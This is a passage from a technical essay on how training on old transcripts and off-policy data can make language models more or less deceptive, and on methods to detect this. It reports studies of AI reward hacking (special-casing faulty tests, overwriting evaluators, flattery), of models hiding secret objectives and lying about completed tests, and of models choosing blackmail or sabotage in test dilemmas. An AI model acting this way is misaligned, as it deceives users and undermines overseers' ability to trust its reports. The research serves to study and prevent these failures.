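where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A token with weight 0 stays in the text, so the model still reads it and later tokens still depend on it, but nothing trains the model to write it. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to teach a model to correct itself. A wrong first answer stays in as context, and only the critique and the revision carry loss.

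Suppose that in one of last year's transcripts, the model tells the user that all the software tests passed, though it ran none. The user asks whether it ran them, and in a second reply the model admits that it did not. The new model would make the false claim 2% of the time and, if shown that claim and asked about it, would admit the truth 90% of the time. If each reply is a single option on a menu, as before, SFT on both replies pushes the false claim up by 0.98 and the admission up by only 0.10. Masking the first reply removes the push towards the false claim and keeps the push towards the admission.

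The developer decides whether to apply the mask. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes an optional weight of 0 or 1 for each assistant message, so a developer who uploads the transcript without setting it trains the model on the lie too. OpenAI is winding down that fine-tuning service, but the same choice arises in any SFT on conversations.

A common masking rule is to train only on what the model wrote. For models that use tools, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the loss to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, but not to search results or tool output. The rule works well for fresh samples. In an old transcript, however, another model wrote the "assistant" text. Applied strictly, the rule would mask the whole transcript, but developers who apply it to all text labelled "assistant" will train the new model on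 all of the old model's reasoning, tool calls and answers.

Masking errors can also make a model more capable. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trains models to fix software bugs by imitating long records of an agent's work, which often contain failed commands that the agent later corrects. The method searches for terminal error messages and masks the step that caused each one, which improved performance by over 2 points. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) similarly trains models on mathematical reasoning using only the continuation after a mistake. Deception is harder to mask this way because a lie produces no error message, so someone has to find where the lie starts and ends.

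In DPO, earlier messages are usually part of the prompt, so the loss excludes them. Even if a developer treats whole conversations as the two responses, a shared opening has the same log-ratio in both and cancels out. DPO therefore doesn't reinforce a lie in the shared opening, apart from effects through shared weights, while unmasked SFT on the chosen conversation would train the model to repeat it.

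#### Masking part of a bad answer

A minority of the tokens in a training text can be the ones that spread a fault. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their data were 6,849 medical questions answered with fluent but wrong advice. Using a Llama model that others had already trained on such data, they measured how much the training had raised each token's log-probability. They then trained a new, smaller Llama model on the same text, masking the 40% of tokens with the largest increases.

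| Training of the smaller Llama model | Misaligned answers to non-medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| All response tokens | 8.6% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% |

A small Qwen model gave similar results, with 4.5% after full training and 0.1% with the top tokens masked. In Llama, the highest-scoring tokens were often words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and rarely medical terms. In Qwen, the pattern mostly disappeared after Masud and Parvez allowed for how rare the words were.

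Each result comes from a single training run on a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The top tokens also tend to be those the model predicted least well, so masking them removes far more of the training signal than masking a random 40% of tokens. Even so, the Llama model trained with the top tokens masked predicted the medical terms in held-out bad advice almost as well as the one trained with random masking, so it had still learned much of the medical content. A model trained on the developer's transcripts might therefore learn more from a confident tone than from the particular claim a reviewer marked as false.

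### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A 2025 experiment, which shared some researchers with *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, tested whether a model could learn to cheat from data in which every final answer was honest. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, had argued that reward strengthens the computations that produced an action, and he suggested that perfect labels might not be enough to prevent this.

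In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to solve short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might require a function that finds the smallest of three numbers to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass such a test is to cheat by writing code that treats that input as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and said that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time.

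The team sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one that was not a cheat, dropping any problem where all ten were. A language model judged which answers were cheats, and the researchers then read many of the remaining answers and removed two or three cheats that the language model had missed. This left 146 examples. They ran SFT on these examples without the system prompt, then tested the fine-tuned model on new problems of the same kind.

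The model cheated significantly more after training than before. When the team kept the system prompt during training, the same honest answers made it cheat less.

The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered working around a faulty test "if required" and then wrote the correct function. Most traces were less suspicious than that, and in a random sample of ten, the researchers thought two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

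#### One author, two policies

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the data it trained on, but the data were still off-policy because the prompt used to generate them encouraged cheating and the training prompt did not. Without that encouragement, the model would have talked about the tests less often. SFT therefore made it talk about them as often as it had in the data.

This could outweigh the effect of the honest answers. Suppose a model discusses the tests in 10% of its traces, and cheats in 30% of those cases and 2% of the others. Training raises the share of traces that discuss the tests to 50%, matching the training data, and the honest answers halve both rates of cheating. Overall, cheating still rises from 4.8% to 8%. Now suppose a second model starts out discussing the tests in 90% of its traces and cheating in 60% of those cases. If training lowered the share to 50% and halved both of its cheating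 rates, it would cheat less overall.

| Model | Discusses the tests | Cheats when it does | Cheats otherwise | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model, before | 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Cautious model, after | 50% | 15% | 1% | 8.0% |
| Cheating model, before | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54.2% |
| Cheating model, after | 50% | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |

SFT moves both models towards the same target, so the same data makes the cautious model cheat more and the cheating model cheat less. The real results had this pattern when the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. All three still cheated more than when they were trained with the system prompt left in.

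The results on other models also help to rule out subliminal learning as the whole explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in the text seems related to that trait. This usually requires both models to share the same starting weights, so the effect on other models suggests that the visible content mattered. A subliminal effect may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

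#### Doubts about the experiment

One reader of the online write-up suspected that filtering had favoured problems where cheating was unnatural, so that talking about cheating was the closest a response could come to it. Choosing from ten answers per problem reduces this bias because problems on which the model often cheats can stay in the data. Another reader questioned whether a language model could reliably confirm that the data contained no cheating. The researchers read the answers themselves, which makes missed cheating an unlikely explanation, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

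A more serious gap is that the team did not train on the answers without the reasoning. If cheating did not rise after that training, it would confirm the role of the reasoning. Readers also disputed the finding that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating answers. The ordinary training kept the system prompt, so that model may have learned to cheat only when told to, which would make the comparison misleading.

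Turner saw the result as a success for the view that reward reinforces computations. One reader pointed out that reinforcing a written line of reasoning is different from reinforcing the computation that produced it, because the update favours whatever internal computation makes the text most likely. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning but does not settle Turner's broader claim about computations.

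The researchers do not think this effect explains why leading models cheat, and they tested it only on this programming task. But the developer's old transcripts could easily have the same flaw. If last year's system prompt told the model to keep users confident in the product, an honest reply written under it may include reasoning about how to soften bad news. Training on that reply without the old prompt would teach the new model to reason that way without being told to.

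### Correcting answers instead of deleting them

Filtering removes bad examples without supplying better ones. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared filtering with correcting the examples, using the same bad medical advice that Masud and Parvez used. Epifano mixed it with an equal amount of ordinary chat data and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three times on each version of the mixture. Some versions left out a quarter or half of the bad answers, while in others a second model had rewritten those same answers to be correct.

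| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad answers barely helped, probably because the model could learn the same behaviour from the other half. Correcting those answers instead halved the rate of misalignment. Paraphrasing them without changing the bad advice had no clear benefit, so the corrected content seems to matter more than the new wording. In a similar experiment on models trained to cheat at tasks, correction lowered the cheating score by 21.0 points more than deletion did, just short of the 21.3 points Epifano had required in advance for a positive result.

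Further training on corrected answers reduced an already misaligned model's misalignment by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the questions that had caused the problem. Developers may therefore not need the original prompts to repair a model, though these results concern medical advice rather than deception. The equivalent step in the cheating experiment would be to rewrite the suspicious reasoning as well as filter the answers. The researchers have not reported trying this.

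### Reversing the change of prompt

The same researchers also reversed the arrangement in a method called recontextualization, where the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages an unwanted behaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that this keeps models from learning four behaviours that a flawed reward would otherwise encourage: writing poor answers that satisfy the scoring criteria, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and flattering the user.

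The SFT push explains why this could work. Suppose a model cheats 20% of the time under a neutral prompt, and a flawed scoring rule selects a set of its answers of which 40% are cheats. Training on them under the neutral prompt pushes cheating up by 0.20. If the training prompt instead invites cheating, and the model cheats 70% of the time under it, the same answers push cheating down by 0.30. Asking the model not to cheat when it writes the answers lowers the share of cheats in the data, which strengthens the downward push. The reduction must then carry over to neutral prompts, and only an experiment can establish whether it does.

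In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and SFT used the answer that scored best on a crude measure such as length or use of keywords. Training with the same prompt that produced the answers made the model game the measure more, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraging or discouraging. Gaming fell below its original level when the training prompt was more permissive than the one used to write the answers. A general invitation to overfit to the scoring criteria reduced gaming more than one describing the exact trick, so a developer may not need to predict how the model will cheat.

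Recontextualization may teach a model to ignore instructions, because it trains the model to behave well under a prompt that invites misbehaviour. In the flattery experiment, the model followed 60.1% of precise instructions before training, 57.6% after ordinary training and about 55.5% after recontextualization. Recontextualization also makes it harder for developers to elicit misbehaviour deliberately, which they sometimes need to do when testing.

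The evidence on deception is weaker. In an early version of the work, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favoured lies that a weak detector missed. Recontextualization reduced deception compared with ordinary training, but the team later found that the change of prompt had put many responses outside GRPO's limits on off-policy updates, so those responses had no effect on training. Irrelevant prompts produced similar results. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%, so the method offered no advantage when the reward was accurate.

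### Training a model to confess

A transcript that contains a misdeed can also be useful if the model later admits it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They computed the loss on both replies, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

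The honesty spread well beyond factual questions. In the tests, the model had a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address while posing as a tutor, and instructions not to reveal it. Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having such an objective. Afterwards it almost always admitted it when asked directly, and it almost never confessed to an objective it did not have. The training did not change how often it pursued the secret objectives.

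Masking the wrong answers protects a model from learning the fault, but when Li and colleagues masked them and trained only on the admissions, most of the training's benefit disappeared. The model admitted secret objectives far less often on two of the four tasks, and it did not reveal what the objective was on any of them.

Their explanation fits the idea of an error-correcting update. GPT-4.1 already told the truth about prefilled answers nearly every time, so training on the admissions alone had little to correct. Training on the wrong answers alone reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. When the data included both replies, there was therefore a larger error for the admissions to correct, which may have produced larger and more general changes. But training on both also led the model to give false answers to 39% of new questions of the same kind.

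#### Whose mistakes to confess

Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried in 2026 to keep the honesty without the false answers. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and kept questions that it answered correctly 40–80% of the time. They then trained copies of the model to confess wrong answers to these questions. In the off-policy version, the wrong answer was one the model had never chosen. In the on-policy version, it was a mistake the model had made itself. The questions and the form of the dialogue were the same, with 976 examples in each free-form version and 1,188 in each multiple-choice version. (*Spilling the Beans* uses "on-policy" differently, for mistakes that the training teaches the model to make.)

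Chaurasia and colleagues measured honesty under pressure by presenting a right or wrong answer as the model's own and telling the model to defend it and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was true. The score is the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, in percentage points. They measured factual reliability on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using only those that the model had answered correctly before training.

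| Measure | Untrained | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score under pressure to conceal | About 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | Near 0% or 9% | 11% | 48% |

The off-policy version was also much better at revealing secret objectives, and scored nearly perfectly when asked directly. But it got almost half of the factual questions wrong, compared with 43% for the original model from *Spilling the Beans* on the same test.

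The write-up gives the untrained model's error rate as essentially zero in one place and 9% in another. The questions were chosen because the model got them right, so one would expect zero, but 9% could reflect variation when it answered them again. On-policy training therefore raised the error rate by either 11 percentage points or 2, depending on the baseline, while off-policy training raised it by about 40 or more with either baseline. All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed, and the honesty test used only 100 questions.

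The size of the SFT push may explain part of the difference. Half of the training examples for each question contain the wrong answer. The average push towards that answer is 0.20 if the model already gives it 30% of the time, and 0.50 if the model never gives it. The off-policy version therefore trained the model harder to say things it would not otherwise have said, which left more for the confessions to correct.

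By this reasoning, mistakes the model rarely makes should teach honesty better than common ones. Chaurasia and colleagues compared on-policy mistakes with average probabilities of 0.13 and 0.65 and found almost no difference in how often the model admitted secret objectives. They also tested whether the on-policy model had only learned to reject its own answers. It rejected its own wrong answers more often than the off-policy model did (47% against 27%), but both models rejected wrong answers from elsewhere 89% of the time.

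Whether the model believes an answer is wrong may matter more than how often it gives that answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, honesty mostly failed to generalise when the model had to disown answers it consistently gave and presumably believed. It generalised much better when the confessions matched the model's apparent beliefs, even though those confessions were incorrect. The model may still half believe a mistake it makes with a probability of 0.13, but it probably recognises an answer it never gives as wrong. The experiments cannot separate the effect of this recognition from the effect of the answer's source.

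Off-policy data thus reinforced the fault that the model acted out in training, but it also taught the intended honesty better than the model's own mistakes did. A developer whose transcripts from last year contain a lie followed by a confession therefore faces a trade-off. Masking the lie is safer for a model that will serve users, but the honesty the model learns may then not generalize.

Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by training a separate copy of the model to confess and using it only as an auditor. The original model does the work, and the copy then answers questions about the transcript as if it had written it. In their tests, the copy detected secret objectives slightly less well than a model trained to confess its own, and revealed fewer details. It was also easier to mislead with a harmless cover story, but questioning it still worked far better than questioning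 the original model.

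## Checking the direction with probabilities, gradients and short runs

A developer cannot tell from correct labels alone whether old transcripts will help a new model, so the data has to be checked against the model itself. The checks below are roughly in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least, and all of them can give misleading results.

### Comparing the chosen replies with the model's own

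The simplest check is to have the new model answer a few hundred of the old prompts, then have a person or another language model compare each answer with the stored chosen reply. If the judge usually prefers the model's own answers, SFT on the chosen replies will probably make the model worse. With 200 prompts, if the judge has no overall preference, chance can still move the result by about 7 percentage points either way, so a result of 54% could be due to chance.

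A judge can prefer one set of answers overall even if that set misleads the user more often. For example, the new model may write clearer answers than last year's reviewers did but leave out failed tests more often. The judge should therefore also count how often each set misleads the user. If 8% of the chosen replies mislead the user and only 3% of the new model's answers do, SFT pushes towards misleading answers, however good the other 92% are.

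Comparing the stored replies with the model's own is less decisive for DPO, because Geng and colleagues showed that a model can learn from the difference between two replies that are both worse than its own. The judge should also compare the two stored replies with each other and note whether they differ in honesty or mainly in length or tone.

The judge may also be wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the preference model Anthropic used in RLHF worked less well than a language model told what to look for when each was used to select training examples about ethical dilemmas for Claude models. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of good behaviour in those situations. A judge from the same family as the new model may therefore share its blind spots.

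### Log-probabilities before training

Next, the developer can run the new model once over every stored pair, record the log-probability of each reply, and compare these values with those of the model's own answers to the same prompts. Suppose the model's own answers average −0.4 per token and the rejected replies average −2.5. The new model would almost never generate those rejected replies, so penalising them corrects little and may shift probability towards whatever the model already generates most often.

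Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, treat a large gap between the two per-token averages, in either direction, as a warning. If the model already strongly prefers the chosen reply, it learns little from the pair, but its weights still change. If it strongly prefers the rejected one, reversing that preference takes a large change. They sorted pairs into four groups by a risk score based on this gap. General ability fell by 0.08 points with the lowest-risk group and 0.84 with the highest, while preference accuracy improved by 3.33 points with both. These losses are small, and they concern general ability rather than any unwanted behaviour.

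Differences in length distort total log-probabilities. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a chosen reply of 100 tokens loses 5 and a rejected reply of 300 tokens loses 15. The DPO margin then grows by 10, although the model has learned nothing about which reply is better. Per-token averages avoid this problem, but one false sentence in a long and otherwise ordinary report can barely change the average.

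These numbers cover only the two stored replies, so they cannot show the direction of the update. The CHES score predicts whether the chosen reply will lose probability but not which replies will gain it.

### The first-order test

Gradients can predict what happens to replies outside the data. Let $g_y=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the direction in which a small change of weights raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on one DPO pair changes the weights by

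$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w-g_l).$$

For a small change of weights, the log-probability of any other response $z$ changes by about the inner product of $g_z$ and $\Delta\theta$. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion, and it gives

$$\Delta\log\pi(z)\;\approx\;\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\langle g_z,\;g_w-g_l\rangle.$$

The step size and the DPO weight are both positive, so the inner product determines the sign of the change. If the inner product is positive, training on the pair makes $z$ more likely. For SFT on the chosen reply, the change is $\eta\,\langle g_z,g_w\rangle$. The response $z$ can belong to a different prompt from the pair, in which case $g_z$ is computed with that prompt.

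A single reply is a poor guide to a behaviour, so the developer should sample many replies from the new model, have a judge pick out the deceptive ones, and average their gradients. If $P(B)$ is the total probability of all deceptive replies, then

$$\nabla_\theta\log P(B)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g_z\mid z\in B\big].$$

The inner product of this average with $g_w-g_l$ therefore shows whether the update makes deception as a whole more or less common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) proves the same kind of identity and uses it to estimate how often a model fails. The identity holds only for samples from the current policy, so deceptive responses from last year's model cannot be used in place of the new model's.

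The developer should repeat the calculation with the good replies. The average of $g_z$ over all of a policy's own responses is zero, so with enough samples the averages for good and bad replies must have opposite signs. If both are positive, the developer has too few samples or drew them from another distribution.

The earlier example with three replies illustrates the test. In the stored pair, a half-truth is again the preferred reply and an open lie is the rejected one. The gradients are with respect to the logits.

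| Reply | Inner product, old model | Inner product, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Open lie | −0.75 | −1.06 |
| Half-truth | +1.25 | +0.94 |
| Honest answer | +0.25 | −0.06 |

Four-fifths of the new model's deceptive replies are half-truths, so the average over its deceptive replies is +0.54 and the test correctly predicts more deception. For the old model, the average is about −0.01, so the test predicts slightly less deception. For the new model, the predicted size of the change is also roughly right. With a step of 0.5, the test predicts that honest answers will fall from 90% to 87.3%, and the exact figure is 86.2%.

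In a real model, the inner product can reflect features unrelated to honesty. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one response written by ChatGPT had much the same effect on other ChatGPT responses, whatever their content. The same update could therefore appear to raise the probability of both a deceptive reply and an honest one written in the same style.

#### Why the sign can change

The test is exact only for an infinitely small step. For the old model above, it predicts that a step of 0.5 will raise honest answers from 5% to about 5.6%. They rise to only 5.05%, and a step of 0.6 lowers them to 4.9%. The prediction fails because the gradients change as the model moves, which is called curvature. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the squeezing effect to curvature. When training penalises a response,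 the errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

The optimiser can also reverse the sign of the inner product. Most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the pair's update direction is (3, 0.5), and the gradient of a deceptive reply's log-probability is (1, −4). The inner product is 3 − 2 = +1, so a plain gradient step makes the reply more likely. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). The inner product is then 1 − 4 = −3, so the reply becomes less likely.

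An effect can reverse over many training steps. When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT, even the rejected response became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, as did paraphrases of the chosen response. Both gained probability early on because they resembled the chosen response. As the model learned the chosen response, this gain shrank, and they lost probability to it.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* on how well gradients predict the outcome of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, in eight combinations, and compared the two objectives' gradients during the second stage. The average cosines were all close to zero, between −0.007 and +0.028, even when the first objective clearly suffered. The sign of the cosine matched the direction of change in the first objective's margin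 in five runs and was wrong in two. In the remaining run, the cosine was zero to three decimal places. They measured the cosine only five to eight times per run, and compared gradients rather than the optimiser's actual updates. Despite these limitations, the results show that an inner product near zero is not evidence that training is safe.

#### Finding the pairs that push the wrong way

A developer with thousands of pairs will also want to know which of them cause the trouble. LESS, a method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed for choosing training data, applies the first-order test to every example and allows for some of its weaknesses. It works in four steps:

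1. Train a small adapter (a set of added weights, with the original model frozen) on a random 5% of the data for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for every training example, and the gradient for a few examples of the target behaviour.
3. Compress each of these to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products.
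4. Rank the training examples by the cosine between their updates and the target gradients, summed over the checkpoints and weighted by the learning rate.

LESS uses cosine similarity because short responses have larger gradients, so plain inner products would favour them. For 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and ranking took under a minute. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 on three benchmarks after training on the 5% of the data that LESS ranked highest, compared with 46.0 after training on a random 5%.

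Without the first step, the average was 46.2, hardly better than random selection. Gradients from the start of training may therefore be a poor guide, although this version also had to ignore Adam's rescaling. Xia and colleagues successfully used a small model's gradients to choose data for larger and unrelated models. That makes sense for general skills, but the direction of a safety update depends on what the current model does, so the check should use that model's own gradients.

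*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts LESS to DPO. It compares the gradient of each training pair with the gradients of 150 test pairs, in which a harmful response is labelled as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. Training pairs whose gradients align with those of the test pairs push the model towards harmful responses. The developer could use test pairs that contrast deceptive and honest replies from the new model.

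Pairs are not always necessary. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a free software library for this kind of analysis, suggests generating several responses to a prompt and having a judge score how far each one shows the behaviour. The library then combines the responses' gradients using a GRPO loss. Some of the same researchers used this method to find the training data behind emergent misalignment. Filtering out that data reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

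Quirke and colleagues also measured how accurate attribution is. They retrained GPT-2 on different parts of a dataset 400 times and compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 for a method that traces gradients back through the entire training run, 0.39 for one that divides the run into a few segments, and 0.26 and 0.18 for two that use a single checkpoint. They did not test LESS, but it makes similar approximations. Attribution is probably more useful for comparing large groups of transcripts, such as those from different product versions, than for judging a single pair.

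### A short training run

Training for a few hundred steps avoids most of these approximations, but the developer has to decide what to record. Ren and Sutherland took 500 prompts from the training data and recorded the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses every 25 updates. They also tracked paraphrases, unrelated sentences, and chosen responses to other prompts.

Under SFT, the responses to other prompts also became steadily more likely, which may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another. In the developer's case, the model could become more likely to say that the tests never ran in conversations where they did run.

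The developer should also track the probabilities of honest and deceptive replies that the new model wrote before training. On average, these will lose probability whatever the training does, because no other distribution can fit a model's own samples better than the model does. The developer should therefore check whether the honest replies lose less than the deceptive ones. The margin between the stored replies is not enough to tell, because it can grow while both of them become less likely.

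#### Following individual pairs

An average margin can be misleading even for the stored replies. After training on the second objective, Bhandari and colleagues retested the first on held-out pairs. They measured each margin relative to the original model, and counted a pair as correct if the model now favoured the chosen response over the rejected one more than the original model had.

| Dataset and order of training | First objective's margin | First objective's accuracy |
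|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honest then instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

In the third row, the average margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the model had become more helpful.

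Tracking each pair also shows where the losses occur. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved, and the largest losses were in the quarter of pairs that the model had separated most clearly. On UltraFeedback, the most clearly separated quarter gained the most. A developer therefore cannot assume that later training will leave well-learned behaviour intact. These results come from one model and one random seed, and the scores are for fixed responses, so they do not show how the models' own responses changed.

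#### Exaggerating the change

A short run may change a rare behaviour too little for ordinary sampling to detect. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating whatever the training changed. At each token, the method computes the logits of the model before and after training and samples from

$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}}).$$

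If training raised a token's logit from 1.0 to 1.1, then $\alpha=20$ raises it to 3.1. This makes the token about seven times as likely relative to one whose logit did not change.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, while the amplified version did so once in 30. Goodfire also tested a small OLMo model during reinforcement learning. After 5% of the run, the model refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the model itself complied once in 100.

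The amplified version gave early warning of a change that ordinary sampling missed. But it did so for only one prompt, and many of the "harmful" answers were just rude remarks about a birthday. Amplification also relies on training continuing in the same direction, so a change that would later reverse can cause a false alarm.

Finding no unwanted behaviour does not prove safety either, because the text becomes incoherent if $\alpha$ is too large. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that some behaviours may appear only beyond that limit. Instead of generating text, their method runs both models over ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose logits training raised most often. In models with deliberately planted biases, the list contained tokens related to about a third of the biases.

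Goodfire stresses that amplification detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are. To find out whether training made a failure rarer, the developer needs its rate in both models. If 2,000 samples from each contain no failures, both rates are probably below 0.15%, but either could be higher. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate rare rates by sampling from mixtures of a model and a less safe variant, where failures are more common.

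Reichherzer and colleagues need fewer labels. They reverse the safety training and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common, label about 1,000 outputs, and use the gradient identity above to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as they reduce the exaggeration. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct sampling. But the main estimate assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling linearly, so it always puts the trained model's rate below the original's. It is therefore better for measuring the size of an improvement than for checking whether there was one. The tests covered only short pieces of code written by one 8-billion-parameter model.

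### Testing away from the training prompts

A model can pass every check described so far and still have learned to behave well only on prompts like those in the data. Kutasov and colleagues found this problem with Claude. Their tests put the model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22% of the time on average. They fine-tuned copies of it on different datasets and repeated the tests.

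| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, the model behaved well in all of roughly 10,000 transcripts, but training on them barely helped. To get better reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues used context distillation with added instructions about ethics and honesty. The advice data were quite different from the tests, in that a user described their own dilemma and the model only had to discuss it.

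Models trained on the two best datasets did equally well on these tests but not on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. In that assessment, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on test-like situations did not reduce misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on such situations is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

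In the last stage of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so the data's difference from the tests does not fully explain why they worked. A developer judging old chosen replies should therefore look at the reasons the replies give as well as whether they are honest.

Small changes to the test can also affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The developer should vary such details and also test for deception in quite different tasks, such as reporting on a failed search or a deleted file.

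### A procedure for old transcripts

The developer with last year's transcripts could proceed as follows:

1. Write a test set with no software tests in it, and keep it out of all training and tuning. Measure how often the new model lies, leaves out bad news or gives half-truths, both on this set and on the old prompts.
2. Compare the new model's answers with the chosen replies. Rewrite or drop the chosen replies that are less honest or give worse reasons.
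3. Compute per-token log-probabilities for the remaining pairs. Set aside those whose rejected reply the new model would practically never write.
4. After a brief warm-up run, average the gradients of the new model's own deceptive replies and compare them with the updates from each group of transcripts. Treat a group that appears to favour deception as suspect, and test it separately.
5. Make short runs with and without the old pairs, matched for the number of steps and repeated with different random seeds. Record absolute log-probabilities and individual margins, then sample new replies from each model and from its amplified version.
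6. Use the old pairs only if they reduce deception on the old prompts without increasing it on the separate test set. If the two results conflict, give more weight to the separate set.
7. Repeat the comparison after any later round of training, since the policy will have changed and later objectives can undo earlier ones.

If the new model deceives too rarely for the fourth step, the developer can skip it and rely on the short runs, since a few hundred training steps may take fewer resources than collecting enough deceptive replies to average.

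## Checking the direction from a model's internal activity

The gradient test needs a backward pass through the model for every stored pair, which takes a lot of compute on a large dataset. Checking the model's activations takes less because it needs only forward passes. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. Many broad properties of a text, such as whether it is a refusal, seem to correspond to roughly fixed directions in these numbers. A developer can therefore find the direction in which the activations for a pair's two responses differ, and compare it with the direction of an unwanted behaviour.

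### Two directions and the angle between them

Xiao and Aranguri set out this method for DPO in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the starting model's average activation, at one chosen layer, over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Take a prompt to which the model responded well before training, with $y_0$, and badly afterwards, with $y_1$. The behaviour vector is

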